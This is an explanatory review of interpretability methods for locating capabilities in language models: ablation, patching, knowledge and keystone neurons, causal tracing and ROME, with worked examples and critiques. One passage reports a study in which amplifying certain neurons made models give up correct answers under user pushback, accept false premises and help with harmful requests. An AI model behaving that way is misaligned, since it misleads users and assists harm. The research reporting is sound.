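# Locating Capabilities in Neurons, Layers, Circuits and Weights, and Comparing the Methods

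## What it means to locate a capability in a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain their behaviour. One of its ongoing problems is localisation, which means finding the parts of a language model responsible for something it can do, such as adding numbers or writing code. Training produces billions of numbers without labelling what any of them does, so researchers have to find the responsible parts by measurement. Depending on the method, they look for single neurons, attention heads, whole layers, circuits of connected components, or groups of weights.

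Researchers locate capabilities to explain how models work, but also for practical reasons. An engineer who knows where a model stores an outdated fact can try to correct it without retraining the whole model. A developer worried about a dangerous capability can try to remove it. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, takes less compute if only a small share of the weights has to change. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups such uses under alignment, capability and efficiency. A location that is good enough for one use can be worthless for another because their requirements differ.

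### The parts of a transformer and their sizes

Most language models today are transformers. Llama 3.1 8B is a convenient one to examine internally because its weights are public, although it is small and by now old. Meta released it on July 23, 2024, according to the *Llama 3.1 8B* model card.

The model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short numbers. For each token position it keeps a running list of 4,096 numbers, the residual stream. Each of the 32 layers adds to this list twice. First comes an attention block, whose 32 heads work in parallel and move information from earlier token positions to later ones. Then comes an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also called feed-forward), which works on each position separately. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out, leaving aside some rescaling steps, the result is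 a plain sum:

final state = token embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

Because the parts' contributions are added together, an experimenter can remove one without removing the others. But later layers then compute on an altered residual stream, so their contributions change too.

Each MLP block contains 14,336 hidden units, called neurons. Neuron *i* computes a number *a*ᵢ from the stream and adds *a*ᵢ × **v**ᵢ back to it, where **v**ᵢ is a fixed list of 4,096 weights. The number *a*ᵢ is an activation, which exists only while the model runs and differs between prompts and positions. The weights stay the same for every prompt once training ends. Setting *a*ᵢ to zero therefore changes one run, whereas setting **v**ᵢ to zero in the stored model changes every run. Papers use the word "neuron" for both weights and activations. Zhang and colleagues mean a pair of weight vectors,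 while Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, mean the activation. These definitions are compatible if a neuron is the hidden unit together with its input and output weights.

The sizes are easy to check. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper, gives the layer, head and neuron counts, and a copy of the instruction-tuned version's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists the same counts. The exact vocabulary size, 128,256 tokens, and the separate tables for input and output come from a Hugging Face configuration for a related model of the same dimensions. Multiplying out these sizes gives 8.03 billion weights.

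| Part | Number in the model | Weights in each | Weights in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | 458,752 | 12,288 | 5.64 billion |
| Attention head | 1,024 | 1,310,720 | 1.34 billion |
| Whole layer (heads, neurons and scaling weights) | 32 | 218,112,000 | 6.98 billion |
| Token table | 2 | 525,336,576 | 1.05 billion |

Llama uses a gated MLP, so each neuron has two input vectors and one output vector, each with 4,096 weights. The weight count for a head includes a quarter of the weights it shares with three other heads. One head has as many weights as about 107 neurons, so a method that selects ten components may have selected about 120,000 weights if they are neurons, or about 13 million if they are heads.

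### Facts, fine-tuned skills and capabilities

What researchers try to locate varies as much as the units they locate it in. A fact, such as the capital of France, is a single association that they can test with a few rephrased questions. Researchers have searched for "knowledge neurons", which are MLP neurons tied to individual facts. A skill that developers have fine-tuned into a model is broader, but they have copies of the model from before and after the fine-tuning. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones isolates the change that produced the skill, even if the skill also depends on weights that did not change.

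A general-purpose model learns arithmetic in pretraining along with everything else, so there is no copy lacking only arithmetic to compare it with. Researchers have to define the capability by examples. According to Barez and colleagues, much of the work on circuits defines a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it. This is workable, but a search run on prompts like "226 – 68 =" might find the parts that handle arithmetic written in digits and miss whatever handles the same subtraction in a word problem.

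In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this on Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the 3.1 model, with the same number of layers and neurons. They ranked neurons separately for symbolic sums, Python code and word problems. The three rankings agreed most when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and agreed less as they included more. So the formats share many of their top-ranked neurons, while lower-ranked neurons are more format-specific, at least for problems that the model already solves and whose answer is a single token. The results could be quite different for long multiplication written out over many steps.

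### Ablation and patching on one prompt

Most causal experiments in this field use ablation, which removes a component's contribution, or patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats them as separate techniques with different aims, while *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) counts ablation as patching with a standard value.

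Nikankin and colleagues used the prompt "226 – 68 =" as their running example for Llama 3 8B. The prompt has four tokens, and the correct answer, 158, is a single token. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. To test whether the model depends on this neuron, an experimenter overwrites its activation at the "=" position and measures how the probability of 158 changes. There are several possible replacement values.

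Zero ablation replaces the neuron's value with zero, mean ablation replaces it with the neuron's average over many prompts, and counterfactual ablation replaces it with the neuron's value on another chosen prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". The choice of replacement can determine the result. The table below uses invented numbers to compare a neuron like this one with a second neuron that is equally active on every arithmetic prompt.

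| Value written in | Neuron tuned to results of 150–180 | Neuron active on all arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None (normal run) | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over arithmetic prompts | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Value on "21 + 17 =" | 0.1 | 3.0 |

Zero ablation disturbs both neurons. Mean and resample ablation leave the second neuron unchanged, so it will score zero however much the model relies on it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these two methods delete what varies across the chosen inputs and preserve what is constant. It describes this as an advantage because it screens out generic machinery such as grammar. The advantage is less clear when the goal is to locate a capability. A neuron that signals "this is a sum" may be essential to arithmetic, but mean ablation won't reveal its importance if the average is taken only over sums.

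Zero has no special meaning for most components, and setting an activation to zero can push the model into states that never arise in normal use. A failure may then come from the abnormal state rather than the loss of the component. The mean can also be unnatural. If a neuron's activation is always either 0 or 4, a mean of 2 is a value it never takes. Resample ablation uses activations from other real inputs and averages the resulting effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that this is a different quantity from the effect of the average activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces the activation with a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible.

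Nikankin and colleagues patched from randomly drawn counterfactual prompts such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They scored each component by how far the patch moved probability from the first answer to the second. With P for probabilities before the patch and P′ for those after it, the score is

E = ½ × [ (P′(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P′(158)) / P′(158) ]

Suppose that a patch halves the probability of 158, from 0.8 to 0.4, and doubles that of 38, from 0.001 to 0.002. Both fractions equal 1, and so does E. But E can be large even when the model's answer doesn't change. If the probability of 38 rises from one in a million to ten in a million while that of 158 stays the same, E is 4.5. The counterfactual "21 + 17 =" also differs from the original in both numbers and in the operator, so we can't tell from a large effect which of these the component handles. Using "226 + 68 =" would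 have changed only the operator.

In the experiments, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLP blocks of the middle and late layers produced the answer. In each of these layers, 200 MLP neurons, about 1.4 per cent, were enough for correct answers when the experimenters held the rest at their mean activations.

Patching can also run in the other direction. Copying activations from a corrupted run into a clean one ("noising") tests what the correct answer depends on. Copying them from a clean run into a corrupted one ("denoising") tests what is enough to restore the answer. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting the models that score answers during training, labels the two modes necessity and sufficiency. Naganna and colleagues used denoising on problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another. Copying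 the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one repaired most of the errors, including over 97 per cent for addition and subtraction. They conclude that the two formats use the same circuit in different states. A simpler explanation is that the copy may have delivered a finished answer, because these neurons are in the layers that write out the answer. The failed run could then have gone wrong much earlier.

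### Readable, causal and editable locations

When researchers say that a capability is located in part of a model, they can mean three things. Representational localisation means that information about the capability can be read from that part. Causal localisation means that intervening on the part changes the behaviour. Editable localisation means that updating the part's weights changes the behaviour, preferably without side effects.

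The standard test of the first claim is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and token position to pick the answer out of 1,000 possible numbers. Only the probes at the final position, from layer 16 onwards, succeeded. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

A toy network makes the gaps visible. Its task is to tell subtraction prompts from addition prompts. Units A and B are both 1 when the prompt contains a minus sign and 0 otherwise. Unit C is always 1. The network outputs "subtraction" when

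0 × A + 1 × B + 1 × C > 1.5

On a subtraction the sum is 2, on an addition it is 1, and the network is always right.

| Unit | Can a probe read the operator from it? | Does zeroing it change the output? | Can changing its output weight change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |

A probe on A works perfectly, but the network doesn't use A, because A's output weight is 0. C carries no information about the prompt, yet zeroing it makes every subtraction come out as an addition. (Mean ablation would leave C unchanged.) Every unit passes the editing test in the last column, even A, which plays no part in the network's normal working. Changing A's output weight from 0 to −1 makes subtractions sum to 1, so the network fails on them. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the capability was, unless the same kind and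 size of edit does worse elsewhere.

There is another reason to doubt that a causal unit is a good place to edit. Because B carries the answer, editing it changes all the answers at once. An engineer who wants to fix one kind of prompt may do better to edit further upstream, where the prompts still differ. Barez and colleagues warn that even a causally validated mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour, and studies of causal tracing, a patching method for locating facts, have found this problem. The same caution applies to the arithmetic neurons. The ablations don't show that training their weights would improve the model's arithmetic, although fine-tuning them is appealing because the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers hold only about 39 million weights, half a per cent of the model.

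Different uses require different kinds of location. A warning system that monitors a model's activations needs only a place where the capability can be read. An explanation needs a place that has a causal effect on the behaviour. Fine-tuning needs only a place that can be edited, even if the capability was originally elsewhere. Removal is the most demanding use, because the behaviour must stop and not return, and related behaviours must remain intact.

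### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The choice of units also affects whether a capability appears to have a location. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts and influence the model's behaviour on each. Removing such a neuron therefore impairs the model's behaviour on several concepts at once.

Suppose four neurons represent two features, which are patterns of activation that each stand for a concept. Feature F is the direction (½, ½, ½, ½) and feature G is (½, −½, ½, −½). When only F is present, at strength 2, all four neurons have an activation of 1. Setting the first neuron to zero reduces the strength of F only to 1.5 and produces a false reading of −0.5 on G. Measured neuron by neuron, F appears to be spread evenly across all four, and every neuron is also involved in G. Subtracting the activation along F's direction removes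 F completely and leaves G unchanged. F is therefore localized to a single direction that spans all four neurons.

Four neurons have room for four such directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis holds that models represent many more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between them. This would explain why polysemantic neurons are so common, and it motivates sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to re-describe activations using a larger set of features, few of them active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

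Neurons are also a natural choice of unit because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, which sets the neuron axes apart from other directions in the MLP's activation space. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. Neurons work well as a unit for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the top neurons for each operator to a recognisable numerical pattern, such as a range of results or a remainder on division. But roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it, so at the neuron level "arithmetic" in Llama 3 8B is four overlapping sets of neurons, one each for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

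## Scoring individual neurons

Ablating one neuron takes one run of the model, so testing all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on a single prompt would take almost half a million runs. Researchers therefore usually score every neuron with a method that needs less compute, keep the highest scorers, and use ablation only to check the final set. Some scores estimate a neuron's effect on the answer, while others only record how active it is or what its activity predicts, and many of the problems in this literature come from treating a neuron's activity as a measure of its effect.

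### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks in a sentence. BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in all. A typical prompt was "The capital of Ireland is ___", with the answer "Dublin".

Their score relies on the gradient, which is how fast the probability of the correct answer changes as one activation changes slightly. The gradient at a neuron's normal activation can be misleading. If the neuron has already pushed the probability as high as it can, a small further change does nothing and the gradient is close to zero, even though removing the neuron would do a lot of damage. Integrated gradients, a technique from 2017, gets around this by adding up the gradients on the way from zero to the normal value. For a neuron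 with normal activation ā,

score = ā × ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

Here P(a) is the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter holds the activation at a, P′ is its gradient, and α runs from 0 to 1. In practice Dai and colleagues replaced the integral with an average over m = 20 equally spaced points:

score ≈ (ā / m) × [ P′(ā/m) + P′(2ā/m) + … + P′(ā) ]

As an invented example, take a neuron with a normal activation of 2, and suppose that P(a) = 0.8 − 0.15 × (2 − a)². The probability of "Dublin" is then 0.2 with the neuron at zero and 0.8 with the neuron at its normal value. The gradient is 0.3 × (2 − a), and with only four points the calculation looks like this:

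| Share of normal value | Activation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| ½ | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| ¾ | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 |

The gradients add up to 0.90, so the score is 2/4 × 0.90 = 0.45. With 20 points, the score is 0.57, and the exact integral is 0.60. The gradient at the neuron's normal value is zero, so using that gradient alone would have made the neuron look irrelevant.

The exact value of 0.60 equals the drop in probability, from 0.8 to 0.2, that zero ablation would cause. The two match for any neuron varied by itself, because integrating a gradient along a path gives the total change along it. The score therefore has the same weaknesses as zero ablation.

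Integrated gradients save computation only if the experimenter scales many neurons together, because each gradient computation then gives a number for every one of them. The formula Dai and colleagues published varies one neuron at a time, which would take 6.6 million gradient computations for a fact with nine prompts. They report 13.3 seconds, so they presumably scaled whole layers. If so, the scores of a layer's neurons add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer, and a single neuron's score no longer has to match the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

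Dai and colleagues then filtered the neurons in two steps. For each prompt, they kept the neurons whose score was more than a fifth of the highest. From these, they kept the neurons that had passed in more than 70 per cent of the different wordings of the same fact. They reasoned that the wordings share the fact but not the grammar or vocabulary, so the second step should remove neurons that handle grammar or vocabulary.

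For each relation, such as "capital of", "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" adjusted the 70 per cent cutoff until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average was 4.13. Because the tuning forced the average into this range, it is not evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

The interventions are better evidence. Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. As a baseline, Dai and colleagues selected neurons with the same filters but used raw activation instead of the gradient score. Zeroing or doubling these neurons changed the probability by less than 2 per cent. The baseline neurons were also much less specific. Facts with different relations shared 1.92 of them on average, compared with 0.09 knowledge neurons.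 In BERT, at least, a neuron's activation doesn't predict its effect on a fact.

### Changed probabilities and changed answers

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) objected that intervening on knowledge neurons changes a model's output probabilities more than its answers, and that these neurons respond to grammar as well as facts.

The effects are small enough to make the first objection easy to believe. If "Dublin" starts at a probability of 0.80, a 29 per cent fall brings it to 0.57, so it is still the top answer and a user would notice no difference.

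The filter that compares wordings can only remove what differs between them, so it can miss neurons that handle grammar. Every wording of "The capital of Ireland is ___" needs a singular proper noun in the blank. A neuron that promotes proper nouns would raise the probability of "Dublin" in all of them and pass the filter. It would also raise the probability of "Paris" and "Rome" in prompts about France and Italy, which might partly explain why facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average.

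Dai and colleagues changed some of the model's answers by editing weights instead of activations. For each of about four neurons, they subtracted the old answer's embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model) from the neuron's output weights and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, but never when they edited the same number of random neurons.

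But this edit makes a neuron promote the new answer regardless of what it did before, so it should work through any neuron that is active enough on the prompt. The random neurons may have failed only because they were nearly inactive. The experiment is therefore evidence only of editable localisation.

### Neurons that respond to a task

Another approach looks for neurons whose activity correlates with a task, without using gradients. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) introduced skill neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as units whose activations predict a task's labels after prompt tuning, which trains a few artificial input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

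A single neuron's activation can predict a label. Suppose it is above average on 90 of 100 positive film reviews and on 20 of 100 negative ones. Guessing "positive" when it is above average and "negative" otherwise is right for 90 + 80 = 170 of the 200 reviews, or 85 per cent. Similar tasks shared more skill neurons than dissimilar ones, as one would expect if the neurons are related to the skill. But as with a probe, a high score doesn't show that the model uses the neuron.

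In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) selected units by their activity and then ablated them. They used 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in English. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other isn't, as in "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". Their units are single dimensions of the residual stream after each layer, so each one combines contributions from many neurons and heads.

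They recorded the size of each unit's activation at the last token of every sentence and ranked the units by a t-statistic, which is the difference between a unit's average activations on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences divided by the standard error of that difference. For example, a unit that averages 1.2 on 500 grammatical sentences and 1.0 on 500 ungrammatical ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, would have a standard error of 0.032 and a t of 6.3. A much more active unit, with averages of 12 and 11.5 and a standard deviation of 5, would have a larger difference but a t of only 1.6. The ranking therefore favours units that reliably separate the two groups of sentences over units that are merely very active.

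For each phenomenon, they kept the top 1 per cent of units, which is 860 in Llama 3.2 3B. When they selected units separately using each half of the sentences, the two sets overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. Zeroing the selected units lowered the models' accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence by 7.6 percentage points on held-out pairs, compared with 1.7 points for random units.

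The seven models vary widely around that average, from 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B to 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B. Ablation effects were no larger for phenomena with more repeatable selections, so a method can repeatedly select the same units even when they matter little to the behaviour.

Agreement is the matching of forms, as in "she sleeps", "these cats" or "she saw herself". The study's main finding is that units for different types of agreement overlapped with each other by 15 to 23 per cent, but with units for other phenomena by only 6 to 8 per cent. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category inside the models.

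One of their controls makes the lower end of that range less impressive. They swapped nouns or verbs to make sentences odd in meaning but still grammatical, and the units that responded to this overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to anything unexpected.

The models also showed no general grammar region. No unit in any model was in the top 1 per cent for all 67 phenomena. In Gemma, the agreement units for English overlapped by 10 per cent with those for Russian and by 2 per cent with those for Chinese.

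### Hallucination neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons involved in hallucination, meaning plausible but false answers. They measured the size of each MLP neuron's output relative to the total output of its layer, and trained a classifier on these numbers to predict whether an answer to a trivia question was correct. The classifier had an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights and drives most of them to exactly zero. The "H-neurons" are the neurons that kept a positive weight.

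In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier used about 0.02 in every thousand neurons, or roughly nine. It classified 70.1 per cent of trivia answers correctly, compared with 56.1 per cent for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, it did worse than the random-neuron classifier in this model, although it was right more than 90 per cent of the time in three of the other five models.

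Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. At higher factors, the models were generally more likely to accept false premises, give up correct answers when a user objected, and help with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that hallucination is one result of it.

An L1 penalty is a poor tool for deciding which neurons are responsible, though. Suppose two neurons always have identical activations. A classifier can give them weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or ½ and ½ without changing its predictions or the L1 penalty, so the choice is arbitrary. If the activations are only nearly identical, random variation in the sample determines which neuron gets the weight. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is 1 for the first two choices and ½ for the third, so it spreads the weight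 over both neurons.

Cavus and colleagues tested for this in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. The classifier still detected false answers. With nine neurons, it reached an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random false answer higher than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. With eight neurons, the classifier reached 0.97 on biomedical questions.

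The choice of neurons was much less stable. Of the 22 neurons that the classifiers selected across three datasets in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier on resampled data, the average overlap between two selections (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either) was between 0.45 and 0.69. Switching to an L2 penalty left at most a quarter of the original neurons among the top scorers. No neuron appeared for all three datasets, yet a classifier trained on trivia worked well on biomedical questions. The signal seems to be spread over groups of correlated neurons, with the L1 penalty selecting a few representatives.

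Their causal evidence is weaker than they suggest. Zeroing the nine trivia neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, but zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the chosen neurons. Their significance test compares the ablated model with the intact one, so it can't show that the chosen neurons had more effect than the random ones. One might also expect suppressing hallucination neurons to raise accuracy, but the scoring counted refusals as errors, which could explain some of the drop.

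### From facts to capabilities

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, returned to gradients. After finding that existing methods often chose different locations when a fact was reworded, they proposed that datasets have stable locations even if single facts don't. Their method, Commonality Neuron Localization, computes an integrated-gradients score for each token of the correct answer and averages it over the answer's tokens and then over all examples in a dataset. For one example whose answer has Y tokens, a neuron's score is

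score = (1/Y) × Σₘ (1/S) × Σₛ aₘ × P′ₘ(s × aₘ / S)

where m runs over the answer tokens, s runs from 0 to S = 19, and aₘ is the neuron's normal activation when the model predicts token m with the correct earlier tokens in front of it. Nineteen steps with both ends included means 20 gradients per token, as many as Dai and colleagues used.

The method is named for its averaging. If an answer has two tokens and a neuron scores 0.3 on one and 0.1 on the other, its score for the example is 0.2. If it scores −0.2 on the next example, the two scores average to zero. Only neurons that push in the same direction across much of the dataset end up with scores far from zero.

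Huang and colleagues then select every neuron that satisfies

| score − mean score | > σ × variance of the scores

with σ usually set to 6. As printed, the rule can't be quite right. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.01, their variance would be 0.0001 and the cutoff would be 0.0006, which is 0.06 standard deviations. For bell-shaped scores, about 95 per cent of neurons would pass. Huang and colleagues selected between 0.08 and 0.28 per cent, so they presumably used the standard deviation. Because of the absolute value, the selection also includes neurons with strongly negative scores, whose activity makes the correct answer *less* likely.

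### What the fine-tuning results support

To check that the located neurons matter, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned different parts of Llama 2 7B on three datasets: GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, Emotion, which contains short texts labelled by emotion, and Code25K, which contains code snippets. The located neurons made up about 0.15 per cent of the MLP neurons, or roughly 500 of them. These are the accuracies after one pass through the training data with σ = 6:

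| What they trained | GSM8K | Emotion | Code25K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 17.63 | 40.80 | 19.48 |
| Random neurons, same number | 0.00 | 14.62 | 52.79 | 22.47 |
| Everything else, with the located neurons set to zero | 25.35 | 19.06 | 44.43 | 28.95 |
| Located neurons only | 24.52 | 23.57 | 54.28 | 34.12 |

(The three scores in the third row actually average 29.61, so the published 28.95 seems to be a slip.)

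Location appears to matter a great deal on average, but the results on individual datasets are less convincing. On GSM8K, the model without its located neurons learned slightly better than the model in which only those neurons could learn. So the located neurons may have been enough for whatever the model learned there, but they were not necessary.

It is also doubtful that the model learned maths. Huang and colleagues describe GSM8K as requiring some multiple-choice skill, so they apparently gave the model answers to choose from. If there were four options, guessing would score 25 per cent. The tuned versions of Llama 2 7B that improved at all mostly scored between 23 and 26 per cent, and were still there after ten passes.

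The paper's cross-dataset results also suggest this. Training the neurons located for Emotion on emotion labels raised GSM8K accuracy by 24 points. Learning to label emotions could easily teach a model to reply with one of the listed options, but it should not teach the model arithmetic.

On Code25K, training random neurons added 12.0 points and training the located ones added 13.5, so most of the gain did not depend on which neurons were trained. Emotion is therefore the only dataset where the located neurons had a clear lead after one pass, but by the fifth pass the model without them was ahead, with 39.9 per cent against 32.3.

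At σ = 3, which selects more neurons, the located neurons kept a large lead on Emotion throughout. But the comparison model had lost more of its neurons before training began, so it started from a worse position. The comparison also doesn't include ordinary fine-tuning of the whole intact model, which would have been a useful reference point.

### What the erasure results support

In the erasure experiment, Huang and colleagues zeroed the located neurons without any training. In Llama 2 13B, with σ = 3, average accuracy fell by 18.68 points, compared with 0.21 for random neurons. Almost all of the drop came from two datasets, Emotion, where accuracy fell from 31.96 to 0.33 per cent, and Code25K, where it fell from 45.95 to 21.95 per cent. On GSM8K, the 13B model scored only 0.38 per cent before erasure and the 7B model scored 0.00, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the method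 located a maths capability.

The effects on other datasets are a bigger problem. In Llama 2 7B, zeroing the neurons located for maths lowered the score by 16 points on Emotion and 37 points on IMDb, a set of film reviews. Zeroing the neurons located for code also lowered the Emotion score by 16 points, while zeroing those located for Emotion itself lowered it by 14. If these were separate capabilities in separate places, the damage should have been greatest on the matching dataset.

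Huang and colleagues say maths and emotion overlap because both tasks draw on multiple choice and reading comprehension. This is plausible, but it means the located neurons support a mix of skills, including answering in the expected format. It also doesn't explain why the code neurons were so damaging, since only about 13 per cent of them were also Emotion neurons.

Raising the threshold σ from 3 to 12 in Llama 2 13B made the selection much stricter but reduced the average drop only from 18.68 to 18.34 points. Nearly all the damage therefore came from the neurons with the most extreme scores, which may be necessary for almost any task.

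### Keystone neurons

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, searched for such neurons. They gave a model four prompts, one each for general knowledge, maths, code and multilingual problems, and recorded the average size of every neuron's activation as it responded. They kept the neurons that were among the most active on all four prompts. Then they zeroed a growing share of these, starting with the most active, until the model broke down. They call the resulting set keystone neurons.

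Ji and colleagues count every row or column of the attention and MLP matrices as a neuron. By this definition Llama 3.1 8B has 1,245,184 neurons, compared with 458,752 if only MLP neurons are counted, so their percentages can't be applied to counts of MLP neurons.

Zeroing 90 of these units in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was enough to reduce accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. The model scored below that because it had stopped giving usable answers. Zeroing 90 random units lowered MMLU accuracy only from 71.3 to 70.6 per cent.

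The model also collapsed when Ji and colleagues held these units at their average over a response instead of setting them to zero. The collapse therefore can't be explained only by zero being a very abnormal value for units that are always highly active. The model depends on how their activations vary from token to token, even though they vary relatively little.

This undermines a standard control in neuron studies, which is to compare the located neurons with an equal number of random ones, as Huang and colleagues did. A random set of 1,000 units from Llama 3.1 8B would contain 0.07 keystone units on average. A method that favours influential neurons could easily include several keystone units, and would then beat the random control by a wide margin on any capability tested.

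Nobody has shown that this happened in Llama 2, which Ji and colleagues did not study. But it would fit the broad damage and the insensitivity to σ. Researchers can check for it by testing unrelated capabilities after the ablation.

Keystone neurons also make the fine-tuning evidence harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues trained only the weights of these neurons on 10,000 maths examples. In Llama 3.2 1B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 29.3 to 50.3 per cent, compared with 45.0 per cent after full fine-tuning. In the 8B model, keystone training added 0.9 points, while full fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 83.4 to 70.1 per cent, so most of keystone training's advantage in that model came from avoiding the damage caused by full fine-tuning. Keystone training changed the weights in both models by only about 0.00000005 on average.

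Training a handful of neurons can therefore work well for improving maths even if those neurons aren't specific to maths. The comparison is only with full fine-tuning, so one would also want a run that trains the same number of random neurons, to check whether the choice of neurons matters.

A better control is to silence neurons that the same method has located for something else. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) reports this experiment for "archetypes", recurring patterns such as a tipping point, which can appear in a text about an ecosystem or a legislature. A model named the archetype and the topic of a text. It got only the archetype wrong when the archetype's neurons were silenced, and only the topic wrong when the topic's neurons were silenced. Silencing another archetype's neurons left the answer unchanged, which suggests that the method isn't just collecting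 neurons that the model always needs.

The sets were large, at 40,000 to 53,000 neurons each, or about 4 per cent of the model. Most of the neurons served several archetypes or topics, so specific effects at that scale come from the combination of neurons.

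## Testing whole layers and attention heads

Models have few enough layers and attention heads that an experimenter can intervene on each one directly, without first using an estimated score to choose which to test. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 1,024 heads. The drawback is that the results are coarse, since a result about a layer doesn't show which of its many weights matter. Most of the well-known work on layers is about facts, while recent work on heads is about capabilities such as maths and code.

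### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigates where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. Its method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___", where the correct answer is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves its activations.
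2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but copies one saved activation back in, at one layer and one token position. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

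The score for that activation is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(Seattle in the restored run) − P(Seattle in the corrupted run)

This is the "denoising" form of patching, so a high score means that restoring the activation is enough to partly recover the answer while the subject's embeddings are still noisy.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. This peak at the end of the subject's name was a new finding. Meng and colleagues also found strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which are expected because the model is about to give its answer there.

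The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added, so this result doesn't show which components supplied the information. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention blocks separately. At the last subject token, the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points in the middle layers, compared with 1.6 for attention. In another test, they froze the MLP outputs at their corrupted values and restored the residual stream again. Restoring it in the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that the clean information has to pass through later MLP blocks to affect the output.

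"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt.

### The ROME edit

If middle MLP blocks store facts, changing the weights of one such block should change a fact. To test this, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats the MLP's output matrix W as a memory, in which the neurons' activations, **k**, are a key that identifies the subject, and the block's output, **v** = W**k**, is the information stored about that subject.

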